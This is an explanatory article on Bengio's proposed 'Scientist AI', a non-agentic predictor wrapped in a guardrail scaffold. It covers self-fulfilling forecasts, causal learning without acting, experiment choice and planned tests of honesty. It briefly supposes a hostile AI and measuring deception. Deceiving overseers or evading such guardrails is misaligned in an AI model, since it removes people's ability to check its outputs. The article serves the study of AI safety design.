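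In the Scientist AI design, the predictor must be able to identify self-fulfilling answers, because otherwise the scaffold couldn't find the consistent forecasts of a bank run. Bengio and colleagues argue that identifying such an answer gives the predictor no reason to prefer it. The predictor only predicts what would follow from each answer, and the scaffold chooses which answer to give.

They also consider a predictor that infers a hostile AI is at work. When asked to explain its data, an honest predictor would report its presence. It would also predict harm from the hostile AI, which should make the guardrail more cautious. This works only if releasing an answer would make the harm more likely. If the predicted harm were the same whether or not the scaffold released anything, the guardrail would let the answer through.

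A more practical difficulty is accurately estimating what would happen after a release. As Hudson and Treutlein pointed out, past data contain no examples of the model's own influence. Asking explicitly about the release of *q* clarifies what the predictor should estimate but doesn't supply the missing examples. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the data. Fornasiere and colleagues call accurate evaluation of these questions an open problem.

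### Whether causal knowledge requires acting

Some critics doubt that any system can learn how the world works without acting in it. As with the lender's risk scores, past records may not show whether newspapers' forecasts of bank runs cause the runs or newspapers are good at spotting weak banks. A system that could publish forecasts at random would soon learn whether they cause runs.

Others reply that a passive system can learn much from the order of events and from people's writing about causes, since that writing is usually right. Bengio adds that the data can include records of what happened when other agents acted, so the predictor can learn from experiments without performing them. He says the predictor's job is to make the best prediction from the available evidence. Choosing new experiments is a separate task that a later agent could do.

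A good predictor can help choose experiments by estimating how much each would reveal. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and a result has a 90 percent chance under one and 10 percent under the other. On average, the experiment would provide about 0.53 bits of information, where one bit would settle which theory is right. If the result were equally likely under both theories, the experiment would provide none. Bengio would have the guardrail reject experiments that might hurt people.

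Until somebody runs the experiment, the predictor has to average over the explanations that fit its data, and this can change which answers look consistent. Suppose it gives equal weight to two explanations, that the newspaper's depositors react as described earlier, or that they ignore forecasts and the chance of a run is always 20 percent. The scaffold would then find only one consistent answer, about 17 percent. If the depositors do react, printing 17 percent gives a true chance of about 14 percent. The forecast would honestly reflect the predictor's uncertainty but overstate the chance of a run, and the scaffold would miss the three answers that are consistent when depositors react.

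Wiblin also questioned whether a system trained this way would be competent at practical tasks, since earlier language models contained a great deal of knowledge but were bad at navigating web pages. Bengio replied that the predictor could learn from records of agents attempting such tasks. He expects it to be more capable than current models because its training rewards structured reasoning and discovering causes.

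### Experiments so far

These expectations remain untested. Bengio and colleagues report no trained predictor, nor do Lu and Bengio, who restated the design in September 2026. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under development.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he planned two kinds of experiment. In one, his team would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare their honesty and ability with those of ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, the team would retrain a larger existing model toward the Scientist AI objective and measure whether it became less deceptive as retraining continued. Retraining is much cheaper, but the safety bound would not apply, because the argument assumes that training starts from a random network.

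Bengio's team had already found that most of the openly available models it tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little extra training on any data. He suspects that the developers had fitted these models too closely to the benchmarks. A lower score after retraining would therefore not show that the new objective had made a model less capable.
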